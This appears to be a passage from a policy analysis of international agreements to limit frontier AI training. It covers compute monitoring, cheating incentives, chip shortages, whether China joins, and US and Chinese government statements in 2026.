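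Inspectors can currently concentrate on a few companies and large sites, because the biggest training runs use many thousands of closely connected chips. This may not last. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take fewer than 450 after three years. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that more actors could then break an agreement, until its rules stopped working.

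*The Closing Window* (2026) considers a plan to monitor chips, track their production and restrict research that would weaken the training limit. A researcher's work is harder to detect than a large data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes checking research through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers.

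Companies can also have a stronger model than the one they sell. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain the longer it takes rivals to see a new capability, because a cheat can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Inspectors would therefore need access to models that companies use only internally.

Even if inspectors found a violation, the other members might have few ways to punish it. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers an agreement between NATO members and China in which no state can switch off another's chips. In that case, a state that cheated would mainly damage its own reputation, which matters more if the countries expect to keep trading.

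Allies have good reason to keep a sharing agreement, since they expect to need one another again and the others could refuse to cooperate later with a state that broke it. That threat may not deter a state that expects a decisive lead in AI. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that a prisoner's dilemma becomes a different game if one side can eliminate the other. Nobody knows whether AI could give a state such a lead, but a government that believes it could has less reason to worry about future retaliation.

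A state might also leave lawfully. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, roughly the fastest a company has built a frontier data centre, while the oil treaty requires twelve months. The shorter notice would make the training limit easier to join, because a state could leave sooner to respond if a country outside the agreement was catching up. But it would also give the remaining members less time to prepare for a new race.

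### Does a shortage make a training limit easier to accept?

A company that postpones a training run to comply with the limit might lose less during a shortage than when chips are plentiful, because it can rent the unused computing time to waiting customers at a higher price. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour per chip, 10,000 H100s in constant use would bring in about $240 million a year before costs. If the shortage raised rents by 60 percent, they would bring in $384 million.

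However, a shortage could make each chip more valuable for gaining a lead. A state that discovered a rival's secret training run could normally respond by buying more chips, but in a shortage it would have to take them from hospitals, businesses or other users. The rival could therefore stay ahead for longer, which makes cheating more rewarding.

In Gan's model, a pause lasts longer when compute grows more slowly. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the pause in the main example would become unsustainable after about 11 months instead of 19. If compute stopped growing, a secret advance late in the pause would take as long as one at the start. The state's compute fell slightly in the earlier example of a six-month halt in deliveries, so the time to respond would hardly shrink during such a halt.

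These benefits depend on the shortage affecting both rivals. A blockade of Taiwan could stop most new deliveries to the United States, while China would still have chips from its own industry. Rostoum reports that Huawei aims to make 600,000 of its leading AI chips in 2026, although they are weaker than Nvidia's best. In a blockade, the American government might want a training limit just as China saw a chance to catch up. If tighter American export controls caused China's shortage, the United States would have less reason to accept a training limit.

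Conditions for a training limit are therefore best when a disruption is short and slows both sides by a similar amount. Even then, governments would have to agree on the limit quickly and would probably need to have arranged inspections beforehand.

### Does China have to join?

American allies could agree to share chips and lend one another compute without China, just as the oil treaty worked without the main exporters. Restraint among allies might even benefit members more than it did for oil. When IEA members use less oil, the price falls for outsiders too, but export controls limit how many of the chips that allies give up can go to China.

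Restraint would still carry a commercial risk, because some customers might switch to Chinese models if allied companies limited their services. The longer the limits lasted, the less likely those customers would be to return.

A limit on frontier training is much harder to keep if China doesn't join. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. In Gan's model, a leader with a six-month lead could stop training completely and stay ahead for 12 months, because a follower learns less from the leader as the gap narrows. On this model, allies could stop training for a few months during an emergency without losing their lead. But the 12-month figure comes from an assumed scenario, and a nervous government would probably restart well before then.

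*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes using export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions to pressure states outside the agreement. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten. It could instead offer China more chips in return for a training limit. This would make membership more attractive, but it would also let China catch up faster if it cheated. In Gan's model, giving the follower as much research capacity as the leader cuts the time to catch up from 12 months to 4.4, even if the follower can no longer learn from the leader.

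China would also have reason to reject a limit that froze an American lead. In Gan's main example, each side expects half of the control over the outcome if they race. If the leader expects 60 percent, the follower gains less from cooperation, and the pause lasts about three months instead of 19. China might accept a temporary limit in exchange for something it valued, such as access to civilian AI or a promise that the limit would not become permanent.

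China could join a separate agreement to limit training without joining the sharing system. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would have to promise chips to the rival whose access they now restrict. But separate agreements would not remove the conflict between limiting training and competing with China. Rostoum wants export controls to keep China short of compute, and China could reasonably doubt that a country following this advice wanted a training limit only for safety.

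### What have governments said?

Companies were the first to call for a slower pace in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing frontier AI development worldwide and said this would require cooperation with China. The heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the idea. Companies might welcome a limit because they fear the technology, but Fudenberg and Koh note that critics worry intervention could protect the leading firms from competition.

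Amodei also called for continued restrictions on chip sales to China and warned against a Chinese lead, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). He also called for open and inclusive development.

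Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. This is an outside assessment, not an official refusal. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) also reported that China had released an updated framework for AI risks. China's government therefore takes some risks seriously, but it might still reject a training limit.

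Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September. Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*) and planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such talks could help if the two governments are in a trust dilemma, but they would not by themselves remove the gains from cheating.

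On 19 November, just after the United States had tightened its chip export rules, the presidents held their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen. They discussed trade, oil shipments and AI, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

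European governments were not parties to these bilateral agreements. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a developer that crosses a training-compute threshold takes on extra safety duties but may still train its model. The Commission's proposed chip law focuses on securing supply. Neither requires member states to give compute to a partner outside the Union or to stop frontier training.

The American and Chinese statements show that both governments are willing to discuss AI risks. They are much weaker evidence that either would accept a training limit, because neither has yet agreed to give up a training run or let the other inspect its data centres.
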